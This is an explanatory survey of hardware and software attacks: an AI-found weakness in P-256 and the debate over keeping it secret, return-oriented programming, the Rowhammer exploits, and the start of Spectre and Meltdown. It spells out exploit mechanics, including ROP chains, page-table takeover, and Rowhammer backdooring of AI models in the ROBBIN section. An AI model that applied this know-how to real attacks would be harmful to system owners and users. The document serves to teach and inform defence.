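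Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of the attack. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its list of algorithms approved for secret information and required a larger curve, while accepting RSA at a lower level of security. It also advised suppliers that had not yet moved to elliptic curves against spending much on the move. The NSA attributed this advice to progress in quantum computing, but Wang finds this odd because a large quantum computer would break RSA too. The evidence is circumstantial. If Wang is right, the case resembles DES, but with a worse outcome for the public. IBM used its secret knowledge to strengthen a cipher that everyone could use. The NSA would have moved government secrets to safer curves and left most of the internet on weaker ones, with only a recommendation to switch.

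### Is it right to keep an attack secret?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that people who find a dangerous weakness should give defenders time before revealing it, but opposes slowing the research that leads to such discoveries. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that the research should continue because trust in a cipher comes from its surviving serious attempts to break it, and because no country or small group of labs can keep mathematics to itself. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports her last point.

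Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument and have so far acted on both parts of it. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder outside researchers from doing the kind of open testing she recommends.

OpenAI has also reportedly limited the research itself. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography because he feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Secrecy about methods has a similar justification. Once a method is public, anyone with enough computing power can use it on old messages and against systems that their owners can't replace quickly. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read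 later, and changing algorithms doesn't protect what they have already recorded.

How much secrecy helps depends on how long it lasts. IBM's secret lasted about 16 years, but DES users did not need the time because the defence was in the cipher from the start. Later secrets seem to have lasted less long. In his 2004 essay, Schneier wrote that academics had found a flaw in SHA, another NSA algorithm, only four years after the agency said it had found it. He now expects OpenAI's halt to help for "a few months", until openly available models catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the deadline for US federal agencies has been brought forward from 2035 to 2030. If Schneier is roughly right, other people will find the attack while many systems are still exposed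 to it, though secrecy would still give the most important systems a head start.

While an attack is secret, outsiders have to act without knowing what they are defending against. Otto's article linked the NSA's warning to papers on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier, a connection the companies later denied. Soghoian worries that alarm will push organisations into a hasty migration that takes important systems down. He also argues that if the NSA did know about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, people outside the intelligence agencies should have had a say. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

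Even the recommended move to post-quantum algorithms depends partly on trust. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier at first, because cryptographers have studied these algorithms for less time than the ones they replace, which could make them easier targets for AI. Anthropic's papers describe an attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but it would need a quantum computer of what Goldwasser calls "astronomical proportions". Valsorda finds this reassuring, since it suggests that the labs have examined the new standards and that this is the best attack they found. But outsiders can judge only the attacks that the labs decide to publish.

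## How can an attacker run a program without adding any code?

A programmer who calls himself Solar Designer wrote a defence for Linux against the usual way of taking over a program, and in the summer of 1997 he published an attack that got round it. Chip makers and operating system developers still built the same kind of defence into their products, apparently because attacks like his seemed too limited to matter much. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that such attacks were not limited in that way.

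### The return address

Format string attacks and buffer overflows can both overwrite a return address on the stack. This lets an attacker redirect the program, because a function ends with a return instruction, which takes the next word off the stack and jumps to whatever address it contains.

A test program in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) has a function that copies a user's text into a 64-byte space on the stack without checking the length. The function's return address begins 68 bytes after the start of that space, because four bytes of bookkeeping data lie in between. An attacker who sends 68 bytes of filler followed by an address therefore chooses where the processor goes when the function returns.

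According to Shacham, an attacker must divert the program from its normal course and make it do something the attacker wants. In the classic buffer overflow, one input does both. It contains machine code and the address where that code will be stored, so the function "returns" to the attacker's code.

### Memory that is writable or executable, but never both

StackGuard's canary makes the diversion harder. Solar Designer's patch instead targeted the injected code, by preventing the processor from executing anything on the stack. A later Linux project, PaX, extended the rule to all of a program's memory, so that any part could be writable or executable but not both. Security researchers write this as W⊕X. An attacker's input always arrives in writable memory, so it can't run. OpenBSD adopted a similar protection, AMD and Intel added hardware support, and Microsoft used that support starting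 with Windows XP Service Pack 2.

W⊕X stops injected code from running, and people concluded from this that an attacker who cannot add code cannot run a program of their own. That conclusion assumes that stopping malicious code also stops malicious computation. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues call this a "flawed, but pervasive, assumption" in *Return-Oriented Programming*.

### Borrowing whole functions

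In June 1997, Solar Designer told Linux developers in *Non-executable stack patch* (Solar Designer, 1997) that an attacker could get around his patch, and that the best method was probably return-into-libc. Libc is the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, and its `system` function runs any command it receives.

On 10 August he posted working exploits in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (Solar Designer, 1997). The simplest replaces the return address with the address of `system`. It also puts the address of the text `/bin/sh`, the name of the command shell, just beyond the return address, where `system` reads its argument. This text, like `system`, is already in libc. The vulnerable function then returns into `system`, which opens a shell even though the attacker has supplied only addresses.

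The same message included a partial fix. Most overflows happen while a program copies text, and copying stops at a zero byte. Solar Designer therefore moved the libraries to addresses that contain a zero byte, so that an attacker could write the address of `system` but not the argument after it. He admitted that an attacker might still find a single function that did enough harm without an argument. In a short Q&A from early 1998, he acknowledged that attackers could bypass the patch, but said that it was still worth using and that people should fix known overflows regardless.

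Roemer and colleagues credit John McDonald with chaining several library calls in 1999. McDonald's chain could call the function that changes memory permissions to make a region executable, then run injected code there. On an ordinary computer, this was usually enough to defeat W⊕X.

Shacham gives two reasons why the industry deployed it anyway. A chain of library calls seemed able to run only one function after another, without the loops and decisions of a real program. Library maintainers could also remove dangerous functions such as `system`, leaving the attacker with fewer functions to call.

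### Borrowing fragments

An attacker can also reuse existing code on 64-bit Linux, although the move to 64-bit processors seemed to help defenders. A function on 64-bit Linux takes its first six arguments from registers, the small storage slots inside the processor, so an attacker who controls only the stack can't simply put the argument for `system` there. Krahmer (2005), in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*, filled the registers using pieces of existing functions. Near the end of many functions, a few instructions copy words from the stack into registers and then return. The return also takes its destination from the stack, so the attacker can send the processor to another piece. With three such pieces, Krahmer called `system` on a test server and got a shell.

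Krahmer still needed `system`. Shacham dispensed with whole functions. As an illustration, suppose an attacker wants to add 5 to a number stored in memory, and the program's existing code happens to contain these three fragments:

- **Load:** take the next two words off the stack, put them in registers A and B, and return.
- **Add:** add the number at address B to A, and return.
- **Store:** write A to address B, and return.

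The attacker overwrites the stack with five words, starting at the return address.

| Word on the stack | What happens |
|---|---|
| Address of the load fragment | The vulnerable function returns into the load fragment |
| 5 | The load fragment puts this in A |
| Address of the number | The load fragment puts this in B |
| Address of the add fragment | The load fragment returns here, and A becomes the number plus 5 |
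| Address of the store fragment | The add fragment returns here, and the sum replaces the number |

The store fragment then returns to the next address on the stack, so the chain can be as long as the attacker likes. The stack is now in effect the program, and the stack pointer, which tracks the next word to take, does the job of the register that normally tracks the processor's place in the code.

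To compute anything at all, a chain also has to repeat steps and make choices. Repeating is easy: one fragment moves the stack pointer back to an earlier word. For a choice, Shacham uses fragments that leave a value *c* in memory, equal to 1 if a condition is true and 0 if it is false. In the processor's arithmetic −*c* is then a word of all ones or all zeros. If *d* is the distance to jump, the chain calculates

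new stack pointer = old stack pointer + (*d* AND −*c*)

which adds *d* if the condition is true and nothing if it is false. With loading, storing, arithmetic and conditional jumps, the set of fragments is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a normal program can. Shacham called the method return-oriented programming. Removing `system` from the library makes no difference to it.

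Real fragments are less tidy than the ones in the table. The most convenient fragment for addition that Shacham found in libc also writes a register onto the stack, which damages the chain. If the fragment is used in a loop, the chain must include steps to repair the damage on each pass.

### Instructions nobody wrote

Fragments are plentiful on x86, the processor family in most PCs, because its instructions vary in length and can begin at any byte. The processor decodes from wherever a jump lands, even in the middle of an instruction. Shacham gives this example from libc:

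`f7 c7 07 00 00 00 0f 95 45 c3`

The compiler generated these bytes as two instructions, a test followed by a conditional write. If the processor starts one byte later, it decodes the rest as four instructions: a write to memory, a swap of two registers, an increment and a return. The return is the last byte, `c3`, which is part of a memory offset in the compiler's version.

Shacham counted 5,483 `c3` bytes in the exported functions of his copy of libc, and only 3,429 were intended returns. A modified compiler could avoid most of the others, though the code would run somewhat slower. That wouldn't stop the attack, because an attacker could still start in the middle of an instruction and run on to an intended return.

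These hidden instructions help an attacker but aren't required. Roemer and colleagues also built a Turing-complete set of fragments on SPARC, a processor that has no hidden instructions because all its instructions have the same length and start at fixed positions. They acknowledge that McDonald's trick already worked on most desktop systems, so an attacker could use a short chain to switch off the protection and then run ordinary code. The ability to compute anything with borrowed fragments matters where the protection can't be switched off.

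### A voting machine that refused to execute data

The AVC Advantage, which Sequoia designed in the early 1980s, was such a machine. New Jersey and Louisiana were among the states still using later versions when *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) described an attack on it. Its software was in read-only chips. If the processor tried to fetch an instruction from writable memory, a circuit that no program could override interrupted it, and the machine halted with an error message.

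The team had no source code and no documentation beyond what was on Sequoia's website. They worked from a second-hand memory cartridge and one of five machines that the computer scientist Andrew Appel had bought for $82 in total from a North Carolina county, which had originally paid $5,200 apiece. They traced the circuit boards with a bright light and a magnifying glass, worked out what the hardware did in about six person-weeks, and built a simulator.

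Researchers built a Turing-complete set of fragments from the 16 kilobytes of code and data in a voting machine's basic control software. To run them, they used a buffer overflow in a program that reads a second cartridge and isn't normally used in elections. The overflow let them write only about a dozen bytes in the right place, but this was enough to point the stack at a longer chain of fragment addresses that the machine had already copied from the cartridge as data.

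The attacker needs time alone with the machine the night before an election to pick its locks, insert a prepared cartridge, trigger the overflow and turn the power switch off. The switch only sends a signal to the software, so the chain keeps running on the battery with the displays blank, though Checkoway and colleagues had not managed to turn off one backlight. In the morning, the chain imitates a normal start and lets the legitimate program run the election. After the polls close, it moves half of one candidate's votes to another and changes the individual vote records to match. The version they studied had no paper trail to check against. They wrote the exploit almost entirely in the simulator, and it worked on the real machine on the first attempt. The project took under 16 person-months, and they estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000.

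Sequoia's circuit worked as intended throughout, since the processor never executed an instruction from writable memory. But it blocked only code injection, and a fair election depends on the broader guarantee that outsiders cannot control what the program does with the votes. Even the classic overflow attack relied partly on code already in the program. *Exploit Programming*, an article on the theory of such attacks, points out that the program's own copying loop put the attacker's bytes on the stack and its own return instruction jumped to them. W⊕X stopped those bytes from running, but attackers could still use the program's own code.

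### Defences against borrowed code

A chain is mostly a list of addresses, so one defence, address space layout randomisation, loads libraries at a different random place each time a program starts. It hinders return-into-libc and longer chains equally. Its weakness, as Roemer and colleagues explain, is that each library moves as a block. If another flaw reveals the address of one instruction in libc, the attacker can calculate the rest. Sometimes the attacker can instead guess addresses until one works.

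Other defences checked for unusual use of return instructions. *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns* (Checkoway, Davi and colleagues, 2010) showed how to evade them on x86 and ARM processors by building Turing-complete sets of instruction sequences that use other instructions with the same effect as a return.

Control-flow integrity goes further and aims to prevent the diversion itself. The compiler maps the program's possible paths in advance, and every jump must go to a valid destination on that map (*A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, 2025). How much this helps depends on the map. If a hundred places in a program call the same function, a simple map allows that function to return to any of them, which leaves an attacker plenty of choice.

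A shadow stack stops an attacker from choosing where a function returns. On each call, the processor saves a second copy of the return address in a protected area. On each return, it compares the copies and raises an error if they differ, so the chain in the table would fail at its first word. An attacker who could overwrite both copies would pass the check, so *WATSON* (2026), a design for small embedded devices, guards the second copy with a debugging feature of the processor. But a shadow stack checks only returns. Programs also jump to addresses stored in ordinary variables, and an attacker can still divert the program by overwriting one of those. Intel therefore pairs its shadow stack with Indirect Branch Tracking, which requires such jumps to land on marked entry points.

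All these defences assume that the attacker has to divert the program, but a data-only attack doesn't. For example, a server might record in a variable whether a user has logged in. An overflow that reaches that variable but not the return address can change "no" to "yes", and the server then runs the code its programmers wrote for logged-in users, even though this user never gave a password. Data-oriented programming extends the idea to longer computations. The attacker finds a loop in the program that loads, adds or stores values, and overwrites the variables that determine which values it uses, so that each pass performs one step of the attacker's computation. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) surveys these attacks.

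Roemer and colleagues recommended control-flow integrity partly because of a proof that it prevents attackers from hijacking a program's path. A data-only attack does not contradict that proof, just as the attack on Wi-Fi did not contradict the WPA2 proofs. On the voting machine, anyone who could write directly to the vote totals would not have needed a chain. Preventing the overflow, for example with a programming language that checks the bounds of every write, removes the shared cause of these attacks.

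### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Non-executable memory and address randomisation have been standard for years. Shadow stacks are still being adopted, although Intel processors have supported them since the 11th generation and AMD processors since Zen 3. Linux 6.6 added support for ordinary programs, but the main C library then left the feature off by default, according to Phoronix's *Glibc Updated For Recent Linux CET Shadow Stack Support*.

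Fedora's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026) shows why turning on the shadow stack is awkward. Fedora, a Linux distribution, has compiled most of its software to be compatible since 2018. But one library not marked as compatible silently disables the protection for any program that loads it at startup. If a protected program tries to load an unmarked library later, the load fails. Firefox and Chrome are not yet compatible, partly because they generate machine code as they run.

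Members of Fedora's steering committee worried that the change would break users' Nvidia drivers and downloaded Python packages. On 28 July they approved it by eight votes to none, but postponed it from Fedora 45 to Fedora 46 and required fixes for both problems first (amoloney, 2026, *Change*). In September, *x86_64* (Moeini, 2026) proposed a patch to add shadow stacks to musl, a smaller C library.

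Windows has a version that protects its kernel, but Microsoft says it is off by default. It depends on another feature, Memory Integrity. Microsoft planned to start enabling Memory Integrity automatically on more Windows 11 computers in October 2026, according to Petri's *Microsoft Expands Memory Integrity Protection Despite Compatibility Concerns*.

*PIMROP* (2026) examines return-oriented programming on new commercial chips that put small processors inside memory to avoid moving data. Like older processors, these take every return address from a stack that an attacker can overwrite. *PIMROP* proposes a small hardware shadow stack for them and estimates that it would slow a typical task by less than 8%.

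## How did a memory reliability fault become a security attack?

In a fault injection attack, the attacker makes the hardware produce a wrong result and then exploits the error, whereas return-oriented programming works on a processor that behaves as designed. Fault injection used to require tampering with the machine itself, for example by disturbing its power supply. Rowhammer, which researchers described publicly in 2014, lets an ordinary program cause errors in a computer's memory by reading from it very fast.

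### One error can give away a key

In 1997 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed how much a single error can reveal. Their best-known example is RSA, whose public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Anyone who can factor *N* can work out the private key, but every published method of factoring is far too slow on ordinary computers when *N* is large.

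Many devices save time by calculating an RSA signature in two halves, one using *p* and the other using *q*, and then combining them. Suppose a fault spoils only the *q* half. The faulty signature and the correct one still leave the same remainder when divided by *p*, so their difference is a multiple of *p* but not of *q*. The largest factor this difference shares with *N* is therefore *p*, and finding the largest shared factor of two numbers is quick even when factoring either one is impractical.

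For example, take *N* = 77, which is 7 × 11. If the correct signature is 30 and the faulty one is 9, both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Their difference is 21, and the largest number that divides both 21 and 77 is 7. A device can prevent this attack by checking each signature before releasing it.

### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each cell stores one bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The cells form a grid, and to read one, the chip must activate its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along the row and copying the contents into a row buffer. This drains the cells, so the chip immediately recharges them. It must close that row before it can activate another in the same bank, a group of rows that share a buffer.

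The capacitors also leak, so the computer must regularly activate every row to restore its charge. In DDR3, the generation of memory then in common use, this refresh happens every 64 milliseconds.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly opening and closing a row of memory cells makes some cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Their program reads from two addresses in different rows of the same bank, clears both from the processor's cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), and repeats. It needs two addresses because the chip would otherwise leave the row open and answer every read from the row's buffer. A control program that read only one address caused no errors.

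The program needs no special privileges and never writes to memory. It flipped more than 11,000 bits in each of two runs on one Intel processor, but only 59 bits in total across two runs on an AMD processor that accessed memory about half as fast.

The attacker is racing against the refresh. Opening and closing a row takes about 55 nanoseconds, so the number of activations that fit between two refreshes is

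64 milliseconds ÷ 55 nanoseconds ≈ 1.16 million

or 1.14 million after subtracting the time the refreshes themselves take. The most sensitive of three modules that the team examined closely needed only 139,000, which takes less than 8 milliseconds. (A module is the small circuit board of memory chips that plugs into a computer.) In all, 110 of the 129 modules they tested had errors, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010. Manufacturers had been making cells smaller and packing them closer together, which made it harder to isolate them from one another.

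### Why ordinary tests missed it

DRAM manufacturers had known since the first commercial chip that cells can disturb their neighbours, and they tested for it. One production test, called "hammer", wrote to each cell a thousand times and checked whether nearby cells had changed. Rowhammer produces the same symptom, but it needed about 139 times as many accesses.

A program that keeps reading the same data normally gets it from the cache, so it rarely activates the same memory row hundreds of thousands of times within one refresh period. An attacker can do this deliberately by clearing the data from the cache after every read.

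Other routine checks would not have helped much. Kim and colleagues left three modules without refreshes for ten seconds and found about a million unusually leaky cells in each. Hammering could flip only 700, 220 and 19 of these cells. The number of flips also depended on the stored data. In one module, hammering flipped about 112,000 bits when every cell held the same value, but 1.3 million when rows alternated between zeros and ones. The team estimated that finding every vulnerable cell in a module could take several days or more.

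### From reliability to security

Engineers at Intel were filing patent applications on the "row hammer" problem by 2012. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) recalls that a conference rejected his team's paper on the subject in 2013. Another accepted it the next year, though two of the six reviewers voted against it. The team warned in the paper that an attacker might take control of a system by exploiting the problem "with some engineering effort", but did not attempt this themselves.

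In *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, Seaborn and Dullien (2015), working with Google's Project Zero security team, tested 29 laptops and saw bit flips on 15. They caution that the sample was not representative and that a clean result did not prove a laptop safe. They then built two attacks.

The first attack broke out of Native Client, a Google system that ran untrusted programs after checking that their machine code contained only safe instructions. The check was sound, but its designers had assumed that the code would not change afterwards. Flipping a bit could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one, and the attack could use 13% of the possible bit flips in its target code.

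The second attack took over the whole machine through its page tables. Programs don't use physical memory addresses directly. The operating system's kernel divides memory into pages and keeps tables that record which physical page each program address refers to. A program can't write to these tables, because if it could, it would be able to give itself access to any page in the machine. The attack works as follows:

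1. The program hammers its own memory until it finds a bit that flips and whose position would matter in a page table. A flip in the lowest bit of a page number, for example, changes page 5,000 to page 5,001. A flip in the highest bit gives a page that doesn't exist, so the program ignores it.
2. It gives the vulnerable page back to the kernel, then maps the same file into its address space thousands of times. Each mapping needs a page table, so the kernel fills most of physical memory with them and probably puts one on the vulnerable page.
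3. It hammers again. The flipped bit makes a table entry point to a different physical page. Since most pages now hold the program's page tables, the entry probably points to one of those.
4. The program can now write to one of its own page tables, and through it can reach all of physical memory. Seaborn and Dullien used this access to overwrite part of a program that runs with administrator's rights.

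The attack works because the flips are repeatable. Kim and colleagues repeated their test ten times, and more than 70% of the vulnerable cells flipped every time. A reliability engineer wants to know how often random errors will do damage, but an attacker can look for one useful flip, arrange for the target data to occupy that location, and then cause the flip again.

Seaborn and Dullien suspected that manufacturers had treated Rowhammer only as a reliability problem. Apart from the 2014 paper, they found no public discussion of its security implications. But exploit writers already knew that bit flips could be dangerous. In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel explained how to use random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, which is supposed to confine untrusted programs.

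Other attacks soon followed on phones, on web browsers and across networks. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) describes one in which a customer's virtual machine attacks another customer's on the same server. To save space, some servers keep a single copy of any memory page that both machines contain. The attacker creates a copy of a page holding the victim's public key, waits for the server to merge the two, and flips a bit in the shared copy. The altered key may be easy to factor, and the attacker can then calculate a matching private key and log in.

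### The "Rowhammer-free" chips

Computer makers first responded by refreshing memory more often. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit in less than five minutes before a firmware update but needed almost 40 minutes after it, probably because the update had raised the refresh rate. But Kim and colleagues calculated that protecting their worst modules would require a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds, which would take up between 11% and 35% of the memory's time.

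They proposed a cheaper defence, PARA. Whenever a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability *p*. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during *n* activations is

(1 − *p*/2)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100,000, the chance of missing the neighbour is about 2 × 10⁻²². Even with *p* at 0.005, simulated programs ran only 0.2% slower on average. But the right value of *p* depends on how many activations a chip can withstand. *ColumnKeeper* (Kakolyris, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lowest known number had fallen from 139,000 to 4,800 by 2020. At 4,800 activations, *p* = 0.001 gives a 9% chance of missing the neighbour, so the controller would have to refresh much more often.

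For DDR4, the next generation, manufacturers promoted Target Row Refresh (TRR), which looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. They advertised the new chips as Rowhammer-free but did not disclose how TRR worked. In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) ran every standard hammering pattern on 42 recent DDR4 modules and got no bit flips. A data field on most of the modules also indicated that they could withstand unlimited activations.

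The team then studied the chips with a custom memory controller and found that TRR was a name for several different mechanisms. TRR can typically track only 4 to 28 rows per bank at a time, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026), so an attacker who hammers more rows than that may get some past it. Frigo and colleagues wrote a fuzzer that tried many such patterns without needing to know how a particular chip worked. It flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules, using as many as 19 rows at once, and on 5 of 13 phones. With TRR switched off, some chips failed after only 45,000 activations, showing that the new memory was more fragile than the old without this protection.

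### Disturbance without hammering, and beyond the neighbours

In 2023 Mutlu's group described RowPress, in which the attacker keeps a row open for a long time instead of rapidly opening and closing it. RowPress needs far fewer activations, so a defence that counts them may react too late. Testing a chip for Rowhammer also doesn't reveal which cells are vulnerable to RowPress. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports that RowPress mostly changes ones to zeros in cells where Rowhammer does not.

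*ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, October 2025) reported another mechanism, based on tests of 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips, a stacked type of memory. Activating a row changes the voltage on the vertical wires that connect the cells in each column. These wires run through one block of rows, and the circuits at their ends connect them to the blocks on either side. Repeated activation can therefore flip bits in as many as 3,072 rows at once, whereas Rowhammer reaches only a few nearby rows. Whether ColumnDisturb is a new attack class depends on how one defines a class.

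So far, ColumnDisturb is more a warning than a practical attack. Within the normal 64-millisecond refresh period, it flipped bits in only one module, after 63.6 milliseconds. Refreshing slightly more often would prevent that and slow a computer by 0.03%, according to Kakolyris and colleagues. But they estimate that relying on faster refresh would cut performance by more than half if future chips fail after about an eighth as many activations.

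Existing Rowhammer defences would not solve the problem, because they refresh only the rows near the one under attack. Counting activations per row doesn't help much either, because an attacker can spread a million activations over the 1,024 rows in a block, or about a thousand per row. Kakolyris and colleagues propose counting activations per block instead, which in their simulations slowed programs by 1.7% on average, even for the more fragile future chips.

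### DDR5

DDR5 memory seemed to resist Rowhammer better. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Phoenix* how DDR5's improved TRR operates and found that it has fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit them, an attack must stay synchronised with thousands of refreshes. The Phoenix attack does this by detecting missed refreshes and correcting its timing.

A RowHammer attack reported in 2025 flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices tested and gained full control of an ordinary desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 devices came from SK Hynix, so the result doesn't show how other makers' chips would fare. DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, but The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this does not stop the attack.

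### Graphics processors and AI models

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000. GPU memory responds more slowly than ordinary memory, so a single stream of reads could not hammer a row fast enough. The researchers used many parallel threads and flipped eight bits across four memory banks.

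In each of five well-known image classifiers, flipping a single bit reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80%. Many models store each weight, a number learned in training, in 16 bits, some of which encode a power of two. Flipping the highest of these exponent bits can multiply the weight by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the GPU's error correction had to be off.

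*ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) describes a subtler attack that adds a backdoor to a model. The attacker first maps which bits will flip in a particular memory chip, then places the model's weights so that those flips have the desired effect. Across three DDR4 chips, the altered image classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer for close to 90% of images containing a secret trigger, while remaining more than 83% accurate on normal images. The changes happen in memory as the model runs, so inspecting the original model file wouldn't reveal them.

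In 2026, three more attacks used GPU page tables to gain control of the card's memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of them, GPUBreach, then took over the host computer, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. It must let the GPU write to its driver's buffers, and GPUBreach put corrupted data there that triggered bugs in the driver.

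NVIDIA's main recommendation was to turn on error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in a small group and detects two. This had been enough because the early GPU attacks produced so few flips. With error correction off, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Earlier attacks had divided their activations equally between the rows next to the target and decoy rows meant to divert the protection. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and uses mostly decoys only when the protection is likely to be sampling.

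At that rate, some groups contain two or three wrong bits. With error correction on, GPUThor crashed an A6000 about once an hour. It could also take control of the card, partly because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error it can't repair, which is long enough to use the corrupted data. Kim and colleagues had warned in 2014 that this kind of error correction was not a reliable defence, after finding thousands of groups with three or more flipped bits in one DDR3 module.

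### Current defences

The most promising defence against Rowhammer is per-row activation counting, or PRAC. Each row has its own counter, so an attacker can't overwhelm a small tracker, and the chip alerts the computer when any count gets too high. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* reports that the industry has standardised PRAC for future DDR5 and LPDDR6 memory, but existing DDR5 systems don't support it. Google also warns that encrypting memory offers no useful protection unless the system can detect changes to the encrypted data.

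Until PRAC arrives, owners of existing machines have to rely on partial measures that often reduce performance. In October 2026 AMD slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer, according to *Безопасность за чужой счёт* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. Antipov notes that ordinary users had already felt the effects, although no real incidents had occurred.

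## How could processors that worked as specified leak secrets?

Rowhammer makes memory violate its specification, but Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, steal data from processors whose final results are all correct. Both use a side channel, a physical effect such as timing or power use that leaks information outside the intended output.

### Stealing a secret with a clock

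Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing alone could reveal a cryptographic key. An RSA device decrypts a message by raising it to a secret power. A simple program goes through the secret exponent one bit at a time, squaring the running result for each bit. If the bit is 1, the program also multiplies the result by the message, and the time this multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

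The attacker times the device on many messages. Once they know the first few bits of the secret, they can calculate the running result for each message and predict which messages would make the next multiplication slow. If the device is slower on those messages, it did the multiplication, so the next bit is 1. If there is no such pattern, the bit is 0. Programmers can prevent the attack by writing constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret is.

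The processor's cache leaks information in a similar way. A read takes about 5 clock cycles if the data is in the fastest cache and about 200 if it has to come from main memory, according to *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017). A program can't look inside the cache, but it can time a read. In Flush+Reload, the attacker clears from the cache some memory that they share with the victim, such as part of a common library. They let the victim run, then time a read of the same memory. A fast read means the victim has used it.

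Leaking information through timing is an old idea. Multicians, a website about the Multics system, describes two programs on MIT's machine that communicated this way. The sender read only certain pages of a public file, and the receiver timed its own reads to learn which pages were already in memory. Text typed into the sender appeared in the receiver a little later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. A channel like this, in which the sender cooperates, is called a covert channel.

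### Spectre: a bounds check that the processor runs past

A processor would waste a lot of time if it stopped for every slow read. With out-of-order execution, it starts later instructions as soon as their inputs are ready. With speculative execution, it also predicts which of two paths a program will take when the deciding value hasn't arrived from memory. It bases the prediction on past behaviour, saves a copy of its registers and runs ahead along that path. It keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise it discards them and restores the registers.

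Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, turned this guessing against ordinary, correct code. Here is the kind of line they exploited, with simpler names:

`if (x < size) y = table[data[x] * 256];`

The program receives `x` from an outsider, so it first checks that `x` is within the bounds of `data`. Suppose `data` has 16 entries, and the attacker wants to read a secret byte with the value 75 stored elsewhere in the program's memory.

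1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of `x`. The processor's branch predictor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker gets `size` and `table` out of the cache, for example by reading enough other memory to fill it. They then call the code with a value of `x` far above 16, chosen so that `data[x]` falls exactly on the secret byte.
3. The processor has to fetch `size` from main memory. While it waits, it assumes that the check will pass, reads the secret 75, and requests entry 75 × 256 = 19,200 of `table`. That entry goes into the cache.
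4. `size` arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the work and restores its registers, but it leaves the cache as it is.
5. The attacker times a read of `table` at each of the 256 positions that a byte could have selected. Only the read at 19,200 is fast, so the secret is 75.

Multiplying by 256 spaces the positions so that each falls in a different cache line, the block of 64 or 128 bytes that a cache loads at once. If the attacker can't read `table` directly, they can call the code again with valid values and time it.

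Unoptimised demonstration code read about 10 kilobytes per second on an Intel-based Surface Pro 3. The attack also worked on AMD's Ryzen and on several phone processors based on ARM designs. On the Intel chip, it worked even with 188 simple instructions between the check and the leak, because the chip could run that far ahead.

They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome's developers had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the team made their own clock by having a second thread continuously change a shared number.

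Variant 2 of Spectre exploits indirect branches, which are jumps to an address that the program looks up as it runs. The attacker trains the processor's branch predictor to predict a jump to a useful fragment of the victim's code, and the processor then runs that fragment speculatively. Kocher and colleagues took the idea from return-oriented programming, but their attack works even if the victim's software has no overflow or other bug. The attacker can train the predictor from a separate program, because the predictors that Kocher and colleagues tested ignored which program had made the earlier jumps.

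### Meltdown: reading first and checking permission later

Spectre gets a victim's program to leak memory that the program is allowed to read, while Meltdown lets the attacker's own program read memory that belongs to the kernel.

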